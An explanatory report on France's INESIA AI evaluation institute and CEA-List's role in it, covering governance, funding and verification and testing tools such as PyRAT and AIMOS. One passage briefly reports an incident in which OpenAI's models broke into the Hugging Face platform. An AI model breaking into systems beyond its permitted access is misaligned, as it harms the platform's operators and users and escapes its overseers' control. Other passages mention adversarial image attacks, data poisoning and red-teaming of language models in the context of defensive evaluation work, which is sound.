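# CEA-List and INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation and security

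## What is INESIA, and who runs it?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems, develops better testing methods, and reports its findings to the government. Britain and the United States announced the first ones in November 2023, the week of the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. ChatGPT had been released a year earlier, and most of what officials knew about the models behind such chatbots came from the companies that built them. The institutes were meant to let public employees examine the models themselves. Other countries then created their own, and the institutes formed an international network.

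INESIA, the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle, is France's national institute for AI evaluation and security. The government launched it on 31 January 2025, days before the AI Action Summit in Paris. It brings together four existing public bodies, and two parts of the central administration run it.

CEA-List is the institute for digital systems of the CEA, France's atomic and alternative energies commission. It has about 1,000 staff and a long record in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a given set. Its documented link to INESIA is through AI Evaluation, a research programme that supplies INESIA's research. Inria, the national research institute for digital science and technology, runs the programme for the state. CEA-List is not one of INESIA's four member bodies.

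### Two steering bodies, four members

The government formed INESIA from existing organisations without creating a new legal structure, according to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025), which relays the economy ministry's announcement. Fabien Le Voyer, who directs Inria's AI programme, confirmed in an Inria interview, *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), that INESIA has no legal personality. The launch gave a name and a common direction to existing cooperation. Le Voyer said Inria had already worked on evaluation with the other three members for more than a year, and had held bilateral agreements with them for several years.

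An organisation needs legal personality to hold a budget, employ people and sign contracts. Without it, INESIA cannot hire an engineer in its own name or sign an agreement with an AI company for early access to a model. One of its members, or another state body, has to do so instead.

INESIA is steered by the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works under the prime minister, and the Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE), part of the economy ministry.

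The SGDSN is mostly a coordinator. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de Mme Agnès Romatet-Espagne* (2026), the record of a defence committee hearing, the secretariat's director of international affairs said that each service stays responsible for the technical subjects it masters, while the secretariat gets the services to work together and form a common view. Romatet-Espagne was talking about hybrid threats such as cyberattacks and disinformation, but INESIA seems to apply the same method to AI.

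Putting a security body in charge of research can cause friction. At the hearing, the deputy Arnaud Saint-Martin complained that restricted zones, which nobody may enter without a prior check, were turning public research institutes such as Inria into bunkers under the SGDSN's supervision. Romatet-Espagne answered that France has about 1,500 of these zones, that 2% of access requests are refused, and that people can appeal. They were discussing laboratories in general, but the issue matters for INESIA because Le Voyer wants to involve the whole national scientific community in evaluation, while a security service may prefer to keep some results to itself, such as how far a model can help an attacker break into a network.

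The DGE has a different interest, which is to promote the use of AI by French companies. Early in 2025, for instance, it gathered nearly 600 respondents' experiences of adopting AI, according to *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, the national audit office. The economy ministry presented INESIA as both a guarantee of national security and a support for AI's development in sensitive sectors such as medicine and education. These two aims are often compatible, since a hospital will more readily buy a tested system. They could conflict if INESIA found a serious weakness in a French company's flagship model, because the DGE wants the company to succeed and also helps to steer INESIA.

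None of the launch announcements sets out a formal division of labour among the four members, but their existing work gives a fair idea of what each one brings:

- ANSSI is the national cybersecurity agency and comes under the SGDSN. It knows how attackers break into systems and how to defend them, and it led a joint analysis of AI's cyber risks in February 2025.
- Inria brings the research. Since 2018 it has coordinated the research side of France's national AI strategy, and it is also a programme agency, meaning that the state has charged it with running national research programmes in digital technology.
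- LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory, has the longest record of actual testing. LNE (2025) counts more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over more than 15 years, in language processing, image processing and robotics.
- PEReN is the state's centre of technical expertise for regulating digital platforms, and sits at the economy ministry. It works with RegalIA, an Inria project that builds tools to detect how the algorithms of companies such as Amazon, Booking.com and Airbnb set prices and rank offers.

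Much of this experience predates the large language models that led other countries to create safety institutes. LNE's 1,500 evaluations are evidence that it can design a fair test and run it repeatably, but weaker evidence that it can find a dangerous capability in a frontier model. The difficulty there is knowing what to look for and drawing out behaviour that the model does not show by default.

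Inria, LNE and Campus France gave no headcount or budget for INESIA at its launch, though LNE mentioned support from France 2030, the state's investment plan. They also did not say how the SGDSN and the DGE share decisions, or who settles disagreements between members. Inria announced €13.5 million for the AI Evaluation programme on 22 September 2026, as reported in LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). That money pays for research projects, so it does not indicate INESIA's operating budget. By comparison, the state planned €1.1 billion for its entire AI strategy between 2023 and 2025.

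### What INESIA is for

Le Voyer listed three missions for INESIA. The first is to consolidate a research programme under Inria's lead. The second is to support the regulator in applying the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. The third is to evaluate the performance and reliability of AI systems, comparing them and creating benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring different models) where none exist. LNE also listed evaluation and support for regulation, but its third mission was securing advanced models, and it did not list research separately.

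The discrepancy may only reflect who was speaking, since one account comes from a research institute and the other from a testing laboratory. But Le Voyer gives much less prominence to securing advanced models, the item closest to what the British and American institutes set out to do. He described INESIA as France's contribution to the network of safety institutes "with a major difference", which is the AI Act.

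Le Voyer argues that the other institutes concentrate on the security of the most advanced systems, while INESIA works inside a regulatory framework. The AI Act covers many systems that are neither generative nor advanced, so in his view an institute that supports the Act has to be able to evaluate those systems too. He wants INESIA to supply metrics, methods and test protocols for all the obligations in Articles 8 to 15.

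Those articles set the requirements for systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applications or helps decide who gets a loan. A provider must manage risks throughout the system's life (Article 9), govern its training data (Article 10), keep technical documentation and logs (Articles 11 and 12), give users adequate information (Article 13), allow for human oversight (Article 14), and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). Article 8 requires compliance with all of these.

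An evaluation institute can help define what "appropriate" means in practice. The law requires robustness, which roughly means that small changes to an input do not change the output in a way that matters, but it does not set a test or a pass mark. For a program that ranks CVs, someone has to decide which changes count as small (a different font, a reordered list of jobs, a misspelt street name), how many variants to try, and how far a candidate may move in the ranking before the system fails. Until someone does, a regulator and a company can both claim to be applying Article 15 and reach opposite verdicts on the same product.

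Le Voyer's promise of metrics across the whole range of articles is easier to keep for accuracy and robustness (Article 15) than for risk management (Article 9). Accuracy and robustness are properties of a system that an engineer can measure. Risk management and documentation are things a company does, and checking them looks more like an audit than an experiment.

The claim to a wider scope is justified in comparison with the British or American institutes, which have no comparable law to support. That scope is less distinctive within the network, because the European Commission is also a member and applies the same Act. The Commission's AI Office also enforces the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. National authorities oversee most of the high-risk systems, so INESIA's emphasis on Articles 8 to 15 matches France's responsibilities under the Act.

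Loan scoring, medical imaging and frontier language models need different test data and specialists, so an institute that promises to cover all of them will have fewer people on each. INESIA also has no power over companies. It supports the regulator but cannot itself fine a provider or order a product off the market.

### What it has produced

The first product Inria announced under INESIA's name was a leaderboard, a public table ranking language models by their scores on the same tests. Le Voyer presented it in early 2025 as joint work with the government's AI coordination team, LNE, the national supercomputing agency GENCI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It was to use new benchmarks in French, including one that drew on questions from the baccalauréat, the exam at the end of secondary school.

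A state has good reason to do this because developers and researchers test models mostly in English, and a model's English score is an uncertain guide to how well it will handle a French administrative letter. School examinations also come with official marking standards, so the evaluators don't have to invent their own. But past papers and sample answers are freely available online, so a model may have been trained on them, and a high score would then partly reflect memory. Exam results are also evidence of performance, the third of Le Voyer's missions, but give a regulator little information about whether the model is secure.

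A second piece of work, ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l’IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025), appeared for the Paris summit in February 2025. It is a high-level analysis of the cyber risks linked to AI. ANSSI led the work, and Inria, LNE and PEReN took part, as did two bodies outside INESIA, the data protection authority (CNIL) and the defence ministry's AI agency (AMIAD). Foreign partners, including the German and Canadian cybersecurity authorities, co-signed the English version. The analysis is very probably the cybersecurity report that Le Voyer says Inria contributed to through INESIA.

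All four members worked on that analysis within weeks of the launch, and it appeared under ANSSI's leadership. INESIA is not a legal entity, so, as one would expect, its members do the work and whichever of them leads it puts its name on the cover. This also makes INESIA's own contribution hard to isolate, since ANSSI might well have written the same analysis with the same partners without INESIA.

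On 7 December 2026, a little over 22 months after the launch, the financial news site Boursorama reported that France's national institute for AI security, evidently INESIA, had released its first publications that day (*La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA*, 2026). Boursorama described France as far behind the United States and China in building AI models, but trying to gain influence in AI security.

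### A network of agencies or a single authority

The Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank, proposed a different design for France, a single AI authority preceded by an evaluation centre. A single authority would have one director and one budget, and Parliament would know whom to summon if a test went wrong or a report came late. It could also negotiate with AI developers in its own name. Starting with the evaluation centre is sensible because a regulator without engineers has to rely on a company's own account of what its system does.

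An advantage of INESIA's design is that the state could use an existing testing laboratory, cybersecurity agency and research teams, whose staff already knew one another. A new authority would have had to recruit from the same small pool of specialists, quite possibly from those same bodies. The design also separates testing from punishment, and a company may show more to an evaluator that cannot fine it. The drawback is that each of the four members has other duties and its own chain of command, so AI evaluation has to compete for attention within each one.

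An official assessment of French AI policy as a whole, by the Cour des comptes, gives some support to critics of dispersed arrangements. It found that the governance of the national AI strategy remained complex during the second phase, from 2023 to 2025, despite some promising changes and several cases of successful coordination. It made a similar criticism of the first phase, which relied on complicated interactions among many actors and had patchy tracking of spending. It is not clear that INESIA, which has two steering bodies and four members, simplifies this governance.

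The audit office also credited France with real progress on trustworthy AI. Its report supports only limited conclusions about INESIA, which had had little time to succeed or fail. The office opened its inquiry on 21 February 2025, three weeks after the institute's launch, and did its fieldwork between March and May.

The Court also found, perhaps more relevantly, that most of the strategy's schemes started slowly, and that by 30 June 2025 the state had spent only 35% of the money it had programmed for the second phase. INESIA seems to have started slowly too. Le Voyer put the research programme first among the institute's missions in early 2025, but Inria announced the programme's launch and its €13.5 million almost 20 months after INESIA's own launch. This delay and the late first publications weaken the argument that using existing bodies saves time. An authority might not have been faster,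 though, since Parliament would first have had to pass a law to create one.

The two designs are also partly compatible. INESIA could serve as the evaluation centre in the Institut Montaigne's sequence, and the state could give it legal personality, a budget and powers later. The hard part would be deciding what to move into the new authority. ANSSI defends government networks and LNE tests much besides AI, so the authority would have to take only their AI specialists or keep borrowing them, as INESIA does now.

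## What part does CEA-List play in INESIA?

CEA-List does research for the AI Evaluation programme, which INESIA relies on, but has no seat in the institute. CEA-List's *Rapport scientifique 2025*, its review of that year's research, places its AI evaluation work under Inria's programme agency.

Through the programme, CEA-List can influence the methods INESIA uses, but it has no formal say in what the institute tests or publishes.

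### From an agreement with LNE to a national programme

On 23 May 2024, eight months before INESIA's launch, Inria and LNE agreed to set up the programme, according to LNE's notice of the signing, *AI* (2024). Bruno Sportisse signed for Inria and Thomas Grenon for LNE, in the presence of Marina Ferrari, then secretary of state for digital affairs. The two organisations planned to run the programme through an AI evaluation centre that would do research, experiments and checks.

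The agreement had three objectives. The first was to research security risks and ways to evaluate general-purpose models. The second was to develop new tests and offer test facilities to companies and administrations, with priority for systems covered by the AI Act. The third was to run a recurring international campaign to certify how well general-purpose models perform on a set of tasks.

An outside research institute is best suited to the first objective. It can also help design tests for the second, but running test facilities and certifying results are closer to LNE's usual work.

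LNE said that the initiative would draw on the skills of all public research, in universities, schools and research organisations. That could include the CEA, but LNE did not name CEA-List as a partner. Le Voyer told Inria in early 2025 that colleagues from other universities and organisations had already helped to build the programme, but he didn't say which ones.

Inria announced the launch in September 2026, 28 months after the agreement. According to LaLIST, the €13.5 million budget is for evaluating the security and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. CEA-List, however, counts the programme among those that the agencies launched in 2025. The two dates could both be right if the state approved the programme, or some teams began work, well before the public announcement. In that case, CEA-List's researchers may have started up to a year and a half before the announcement.

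The budget is low for a programme of this type. CEA-List's *Rapport d'activité 2024* put the usual range at €20 million to €40 million, so AI Evaluation received about two-thirds of the minimum. But the agencies were new at the time, and the range may have described an intention. The low figure doesn't prove that anyone cut this programme's budget.

### How a programme agency brings in outsiders

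The state created the programme agencies in 2024 to bring the best French teams together on subjects it considers strategic. The agencies fund large programmes meant to have practical uses. Inria's agency covers software, algorithms and the uses of digital technology, while the CEA's agency, ASIC, covers components, systems and infrastructure.

Inria's *French Program Agency for Digital Science and Technology* (2025), a slide presentation, describes the agency's mission as building a long-term vision for national programmes with everyone concerned, and linking those programmes to European ones. The state, Inria and other organisations in the field help govern the agency. Inria manages it through a dedicated team led by an executive director, Sophie Proust. Le Voyer is the team's director for AI, and other directors handle subjects such as cybersecurity and cloud computing.

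The state provides money from the €54 billion France 2030 plan, and Inria draws up a programme of projects with other research bodies. Teams from several organisations can work on each project or lead it. Researchers keep their own employers, so an engineer at CEA-List can spend two years on a problem that matters to INESIA while staying on the CEA's payroll. Inria manages the programme and is also a member of INESIA, so it can take the results to the institute.

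A seat in INESIA would give the CEA a say in how research findings are used. Suppose a CEA-List team working in the programme finds a way to make language models reveal private data from their training. The team can describe the attack, measure how often it works and propose a defence. INESIA's members, the SGDSN and the DGE would then presumably decide whether to try the attack on commercial models, whether to warn the developers first, and when to tell the regulator. CEA-List might advise them, but it would have no right to take part in those decisions.

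Inria and CEA-List also jointly lead CAMELIA, a programme on efficient, high-performance components for AI that, according to CEA-List, falls under the CEA's agency. CEA-List's part in AI Evaluation does not make it a member of INESIA, just as Inria's part in CAMELIA does not give it a place in the CEA's management.

People can hold posts on both sides of such arrangements, which makes their affiliations harder to interpret. CEA's *Les grands modèles de langage sont-ils (aussi) des hackeurs ?* (2026) explains the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the Hugging Face platform. The CEA introduces its expert, Cédric Gouy-Pailler, as head of CEA-List's AI programme and AI lead for ASIC. An AI security institute should study incidents like this one, but both of his titles come from the CEA's side.

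### Leading projects or contributing to them

CEA-List has described its role in the programme in two ways. In its report for 2024, it said it was taking part in Inria's agency by leading projects ("pilotant des projets") in two programmes, AI Evaluation and one on digital twins, which are computer models of physical objects or systems. In its report for 2025, it said it contributes to work on AI evaluation and security in three areas: the cybersecurity of AI, the safety of AI-based systems, and the control of bias in generative AI.

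The first description implies more responsibility, because the leader of a French research project normally assembles the partners, draws up the plan and answers to the funder for the results. But CEA-List did not name the projects or say how many there were. The sentence covers two programmes, so it would be accurate even if CEA-List led only one project in each. It also refers to a period well before Inria announced the launch, when the projects may still have been plans.

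The second description gives more detail about the subject matter but is vaguer about CEA-List's role. CEA-List can contribute by doing just some of the work, whether or not it leads it.

The wording of the second report doesn't show that CEA-List lost its leading role after the first. On the same page, CEA-List says that it "contributes" to 19 national research programmes, and explains that this means taking part in projects, coordinating them, or leading whole programmes. It could therefore say that it contributes to AI Evaluation while also leading projects in it.

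However, in the same list of new programmes, CEA-List says that it jointly leads CAMELIA with Inria, and PHOENIX, a programme on high-performance computing, with the CNRS, France's national centre for scientific research. It does not say this about AI Evaluation. In his introduction, CEA-List's director, Alexandre Bounouh, gives CAMELIA, PHOENIX and the digital twins programme as examples of what the institute's work with the agencies has produced, but does not mention AI Evaluation. Most likely, CEA-List leads one or more projects inside the AI Evaluation programme but does not help to lead the programme itself.

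The three areas also differ considerably. Work on the cybersecurity of AI assumes an attacker, such as someone who plants false examples in a system's training data. Safety (*sûreté* in French) usually refers to unintended failures, such as an inspection robot misreading a shadow and driving into a wall. Bias in generative AI includes a chatbot giving people different advice according to their sex or origin. A system can do well in one area and badly in another, and researchers study them with different methods.

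All three areas are relevant to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The connection is least obvious for bias, but the Act's data governance article requires providers to check their training data for possible biases. The third area also extends CEA-List's work from the industrial systems it is known for to language models, the main concern of the AI institutes abroad.

The programme can only be a small part of what CEA-List does. The institute has an annual budget of €137 million and runs about 500 projects a year. AI Evaluation is worth about a tenth of that annual budget in total, across all its participants and its full duration. Even a generous share of a third would give CEA-List €4.5 million, or about 3% of what it spends in a year. CEA-List can contribute more through access to tools and specialists that other contracts have already paid for than through its share of the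 money.

### A larger programme that the CEA helps to lead

The CEA has a much more prominent role in the PEPR IA, a programme that is easy to confuse with INESIA. A PEPR (*programme et équipements prioritaires de recherche*) is a priority research programme under France 2030. According to *PEPR IA*, a page from LRI, a computer science laboratory near Paris, the government made the CEA, the CNRS and Inria jointly responsible for one on AI in a letter of 14 December 2022. They had two months to set it up. The three organisations launched it on 25 March 2024 with €73 million over six years, according to the CEA's *Lancement du PEPR Intelligence artificielle* (2024).

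CNRS's *National research programme Artificial intelligence (PEPR IA)* lists François Terrier of the CEA and Massih-Reza Amini of the CNRS among the programme's directors. CEA-List jointly leads five of the programme's nine main projects. The programme involves 200 researchers, and another 200 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers are to be recruited across the country.

The PEPR IA has more than five times the budget of AI Evaluation. Its priorities are safe AI, AI that needs less data and computing power, and AI that runs on small devices or across many machines instead of in one data centre. The government wanted the PEPR IA to produce fundamental advances, while AI Evaluation is supposed to produce tests and methods that a regulator or a laboratory can use.

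The two overlap. A proof technique from a PEPR IA project on safe AI could become part of an evaluation method, and the same CEA-List researchers may well work on both. The terminology is also confusing. Le Voyer groups the PEPR IA with other national objectives under the AI heading of Inria's programme agency, while Bounouh uses the label PEPR for CAMELIA, PHOENIX and the digital twins programme. But the CEA's joint leadership of the PEPR IA gives it no authority over AI Evaluation, and a result from a PEPR IA project is not automatically INESIA's work.

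The PEPR IA was also slow to start. It launched 15 months after the government's letter, despite a two-month deadline. AI Evaluation took nearly twice as long to start, with less than a fifth of the funding.

### Why the CEA has no seat

The government gave no public reason for leaving the CEA out when it announced INESIA's members, so any explanation is an inference.

One likely factor is that the founders built on Inria's existing work with LNE, PEReN and ANSSI, and INESIA made that group official. This can't be the whole explanation, because Inria also knew the CEA well from preparing or running the PEPR IA with it since the end of 2022. If familiarity mattered, it was familiarity from working together on evaluation specifically.

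The division of work between the programme agencies probably mattered at least as much, since evaluating AI models falls mostly within Inria's field. Inria was therefore the natural choice to represent research in INESIA, and it could bring in the CEA's teams through the programme. Giving the CEA a seat would also have encouraged the CNRS and the large universities to ask for one. INESIA has no staff or budget of its own, which is a good reason to keep its membership small.

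CEA-List's position inside a larger organisation may have been another obstacle. It is an institute of the CEA, so the CEA itself would have been the obvious member, but most of what the CEA does, such as its work on nuclear energy, has nothing to do with testing AI.

CEA-List's ties to industry could raise doubts about its impartiality in judging AI systems, but they are a weak explanation for its absence from INESIA, since Inria and LNE are members and have ties to industry too. Inria has created a company to develop scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, and LNE's agreement with Inria provides for test facilities for companies. CEA-List has 200 industrial partners, gets about 80% of its resources from outside, and runs a joint laboratory on generative AI with the defence company Thales. These ties would call for safeguards if it tested a partner's product.

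## What can CEA-List's methods show about an AI system?

CEA-List has tools for testing an AI system's answers on chosen inputs. It also has a tool for formal verification, which can prove that a property holds for every input in a set, including inputs nobody thought to try.

Neural networks can fail on inputs that look harmless. According to CEA-List's *Countering threats to artificial intelligence systems*, researchers showed as early as 2014 that imperceptible changes to an image can alter a network's answer. Testing can find such a failure but cannot rule it out. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and trying just two values for each would take 2^3072 tests, a number with 925 digits.

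A proof leaves no such gaps, but it holds only for the inputs and the property that someone has written down. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) describes CEA-List's verification tool and the properties it can handle. If a network's inputs are physical quantities, engineers can state the behaviour they want directly. For example, one property of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, requires the network's score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when another aircraft is far away and much slower.

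Images are harder because nobody can write a formula for "there is a pedestrian here". Engineers usually settle for local robustness. They take one image, let every pixel change by up to a small amount, and try to prove that the network's answer stays the same. The proof doesn't cover other images or show that the original answer was right.

### How PyRAT proves a property

Computing the exact range of a network's outputs is usually too hard, so PyRAT computes a range that is certain to contain it. It passes the set of possible inputs through the network one layer at a time, calculating bounds on everything each layer could produce. If the final bounds satisfy the property being checked, the network does too. The network may still satisfy the property when the bounds don't, because they can include values that it never outputs. This approach, called abstract interpretation, comes from the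 verification of ordinary software.

A very small network shows how it works. It has two inputs, x₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6, and computes:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- y = h₁ + h₂

ReLU is a common operation in neural networks that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.

The simplest method tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. The lowest value of x₁ − x₂ is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and the highest is 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 also runs from 0.3 to 0.7. Both are always positive, so ReLU changes nothing, and adding the two intervals puts y between 0.6 and 1.4. This proves that y is always above 0.5, but not that it is always above 0.7.

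y never gets as low as 0.6. h₁ reaches 0.3 only when x₂ is 0.6, and h₂ reaches 0.3 only when x₂ is 0.4, so both cannot happen at once. Since y = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2x₁ − 1, x₂ cancels and the true range is 0.8 to 1.2. The interval calculation gives a wider range because it doesn't track that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x₂.

Zonotopes keep that information by describing each quantity as a central value plus multiples of shared unknowns, which lie between −1 and 1. Here x₁ = 1 + 0.1a and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.1b, where a and b are the unknowns.

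| Quantity | Intervals | Zonotopes |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.5 + 0.1a − 0.1b |
| h₂ | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.5 + 0.1a + 0.1b |
| y | 0.6 to 1.4 | 1 + 0.2a, so 0.8 to 1.2 |

The b terms cancel, and the result proves that y is always above 0.7.

The zonotope gives the exact answer here only because neither ReLU has an input range that includes both positive and negative numbers. When one does, PyRAT has to enclose the function in a band and add a new unknown to account for the band's width. For an input between −1 and 1, the true output lies between 0 and 1, but the band reaches down to −0.5. PyRAT also computes intervals and can keep only the values that both methods allow, which removes some of the excess. In a large network the excess still builds up from layer to layer, until the final bounds are too wide to prove anything.

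PyRAT addresses this by splitting the input range into smaller pieces, or by splitting a troublesome ReLU into two cases, one positive and one negative. With unlimited time, splitting settles any property of a ReLU network, but each split adds cases to analyze. Lemesle and colleagues tested it on a network that detects failures in the mooring lines of offshore platforms, with seven inputs and three layers of 25 neurons. Zonotopes alone proved none of the network's four safety properties. With splitting, PyRAT proved all four in about 95 seconds, though one of them took 10,113 separate analyses.

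Results were much weaker on an image classifier with 2.5 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). PyRAT proved 32 of 100 local robustness properties, found counterexamples to 12, and left 56 undecided.

The strength of PyRAT's proofs also depends on the hardware it runs on. Computers round numbers, and PyRAT allows for this by always rounding in the most pessimistic direction, but it can do so only on an ordinary processor. Large networks need graphics processors, where, as Lemesle and colleagues acknowledge, PyRAT loses its guarantee against rounding errors.

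### PyRAT against other tools

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, whose organisers run every entry on machines of equal cost. PyRAT came second of eight tools in 2024 (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*).

PyRAT came third of 13 in the competition's latest edition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In the main track, it solved 2,679 of 3,373 cases, or 79%, with 1,586 proofs and 1,093 counterexamples. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94%. Most of the difference was in proofs, of which PyRAT produced 396 fewer. Lemesle and colleagues had found a similar gap in 2024 and traced it to problems with many inputs, such as images.

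PyRAT's accuracy is more impressive than its rank. The organisers listed no incorrect results for it, against 94 for the tool in fourth place. A wrong answer cancels the points from 15 right ones. But the organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance, and they catch a false proof only when some tool finds a counterexample. Their longer-term goal is for tools to produce proofs that others can check. A regulator would have good reason to want such proofs from PyRAT, because its code is closed.

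The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, but the total number of solved cases is a poor measure of results on the large ones. Nearly a third of the cases came from one network that classifies sentences and has about 4,000 parameters, while the largest network accounted for 18 cases. The competition's scoring corrects for this by giving each group of cases equal weight.

Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, which took second place, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while CEA-List has been developing PyRAT since 2019. If AI can produce a leading verifier this quickly, CEA-List's advantage will come more from knowing which properties are worth proving than from owning a tool.

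### The defence ministry's challenge

On 30 April 2025 the defence ministry gave prizes for ways to protect AI systems from attack, and to detect attacks on them, throughout their operational life. It had invited companies and laboratories to enter. More than ten did and two won, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Sécurisation de l’intelligence artificielle* (2025).

CEA-List won by combining two tools. PyRAT deals with changes to an image that are too small to see, and PARTICUL deals with visible tampering, such as a patch that an attacker sticks next to an object. PARTICUL learns which parts recur in a set of images, then scores its confidence that those parts appear in a new one. The tools complement each other because PyRAT's robustness proofs cover only small changes, while a patch can change a few pixels completely. However, PARTICUL offers no mathematical guarantee.

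The first winner offered proofs about image classifiers. The other, the company PRISM Eval, had a tool that tests language models by attacking them with many combinations of techniques to see whether they produce dangerous content or leak sensitive information.

Neither the ministry nor CEA-List presents this win or PyRAT's competition results as INESIA's work. Lemesle and colleagues say France 2030 and several European projects funded PyRAT, and do not mention INESIA.

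### Testing with altered inputs

Testers often don't know the right answer for a new input, but CEA-List's testing tool AIMOS can still check a system's behaviour. It alters an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks whether the output is as predicted. For example, a slightly blurred photograph of a weld should get the same verdict as the sharp one. If an aircraft approaches from the left instead of the right, a collision-avoidance system should give the mirror image of its earlier advice. Software engineers have used this method, called metamorphic testing, for decades.

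AIMOS only needs to run the model, so it works on many kinds of system. CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?* describes two industrial trials. For the carmaker Renault, AIMOS generated increasingly poor images of rear-axle welds and ranked several models by how stable their answers remained. For Airbus, it checked 45 collision-avoidance networks for symmetry. Of these, 42 were more than 95% stable, and the other three were only 60% to 70% stable.

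*CAISAR* (Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues, 2022) breaks down results for 45 ACAS Xu networks by type of advice, which shows a weakness on "clear of conflict" that an overall average would have hidden. The answers matched the expected ones 99.8% of the time when the original advice was to turn right, 95.3% when it was to turn left, and 89.7% when it was "clear of conflict".

AIMOS measures consistency, so a model can score well and still be wrong. A weld-inspection model that passes every weld would get a perfect score on blurred images because its answer never changes. The tester also has to choose the alterations, and a model that handles blur may still fail on glare.

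CEA-List has applied much the same idea to language models, in a study of political bias that also features in its 2025 report. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) asked models whether a sentence from the press was positive, negative or neutral towards the politician it named, then changed the name. A sentence that praises someone for helping to end a conflict is positive whoever that person is.

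They used 450 sentences, 150 for each type of sentiment, and the names of 1,319 politicians from across the political spectrum. That makes 593,550 questions for each model in each language, or nearly 25 million across seven models and six languages. They left out sentences that would become false with a different name, such as one that calls its subject the US president.

The inconsistency score is based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of answers is. A sentence scores zero if the model gives the same answer for all 1,319 names, and scores higher the more the answers are spread across the three labels. A model's score in a given language is the average over all 450 sentences. Every combination of model and language showed some inconsistency.

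The models tended to rate a sentence more favourably when it named a politician of the left, centre-left or centre, and less favourably when it named one of the right or far right. The effect was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Larger models were more biased than smaller ones of the same family, although that comparison covers only two families, Qwen and Llama.

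Replacing the real names with invented ones reduced the inconsistency. CEA-List says this halved the bias without harming performance, while Elbouanani and colleagues call it a partial remedy. The replacement also leaves the model unchanged, and it helps only in tasks where the name doesn't matter. A company could use it to measure the tone of news coverage, but not to answer a voter's question about a particular candidate.

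The study is good evidence that these models treated politicians unequally in this task, because only the names in the sentences changed. It is weaker evidence about how a chatbot would discuss politics. The models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3, are also well behind today's best, so the finding about size needs repeating on newer models. The subject fits CEA-List's work on bias in the AI Evaluation programme, but CEA-List lists the study under two other projects, BOOM and OpenLLM-France.

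### Properties that nobody can write down

These methods work best when someone can say exactly what the system should do. CEA-List's *PyRAT's successful performance in a formal verification competition* says that the tool can check whether a network will still recognise road signs in rain or low light. It can do this only if someone can describe those conditions as changes to pixels. Low light is fairly easy to describe because it darkens the whole image. Rain is harder because it streaks the lens, blurs edges and creates reflections, so a proof about a simplified model of rain may not hold on a wet road.

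CEA-List's own researchers argue in the institute's 2025 report that existing benchmarks for neural network verification favour a very specific class of problems, which seems far from what industry needs. They also see a large gap between the behaviour engineers can describe formally and what the tools can check.

The gap is far wider for general-purpose models. Suppose a regulator wants to verify that a chatbot will never give meaningful help to someone making a weapon. To use PyRAT, the regulator would have to define "meaningful help" as a condition on the numbers the network outputs, and nobody knows how to do that. A ban on particular phrases would be precise, but the model could give the same help in other words.

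The set of inputs is also a problem. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^47 possible prompts of ten fragments. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every one. PyRAT avoids this by looking inside the network, but it needs a set of inputs with a simple shape, such as all the versions of an image in which each pixel changes by up to 1%. The different ways of asking for the same thing don't form a set like that.

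Safety is even harder to prove for agents, which act on a computer over many steps. Deleting a file may be what the user wanted or a disaster, depending on what the file contains and whether a copy exists. A proof that an agent is safe would have to cover the computer and its users as well as the neural network.

### Larger models and narrower systems

Researchers are extending verification to language models, but so far only to small parts of old ones. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes guaranteed bounds for individual attention layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. Attention layers determine how much weight a model gives to each part of its input. The bounds hold for inputs close to a given example, and computing them takes about a second per sample for the first layer. Because they apply to one layer at a time, they do not limit what the whole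 model will write.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also applies zonotopes to language models, using CORA, one of PyRAT's competitors. It notes that verifying such properties is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Tools for large networks therefore usually leave some questions unanswered. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) finds abstract interpretation usable only on small networks so far, but predicts that verifying individual properties of models with billions of parameters will become feasible. That seems plausible given how quickly the tools are improving, although faster tools would not solve the problem of defining meaningful help.

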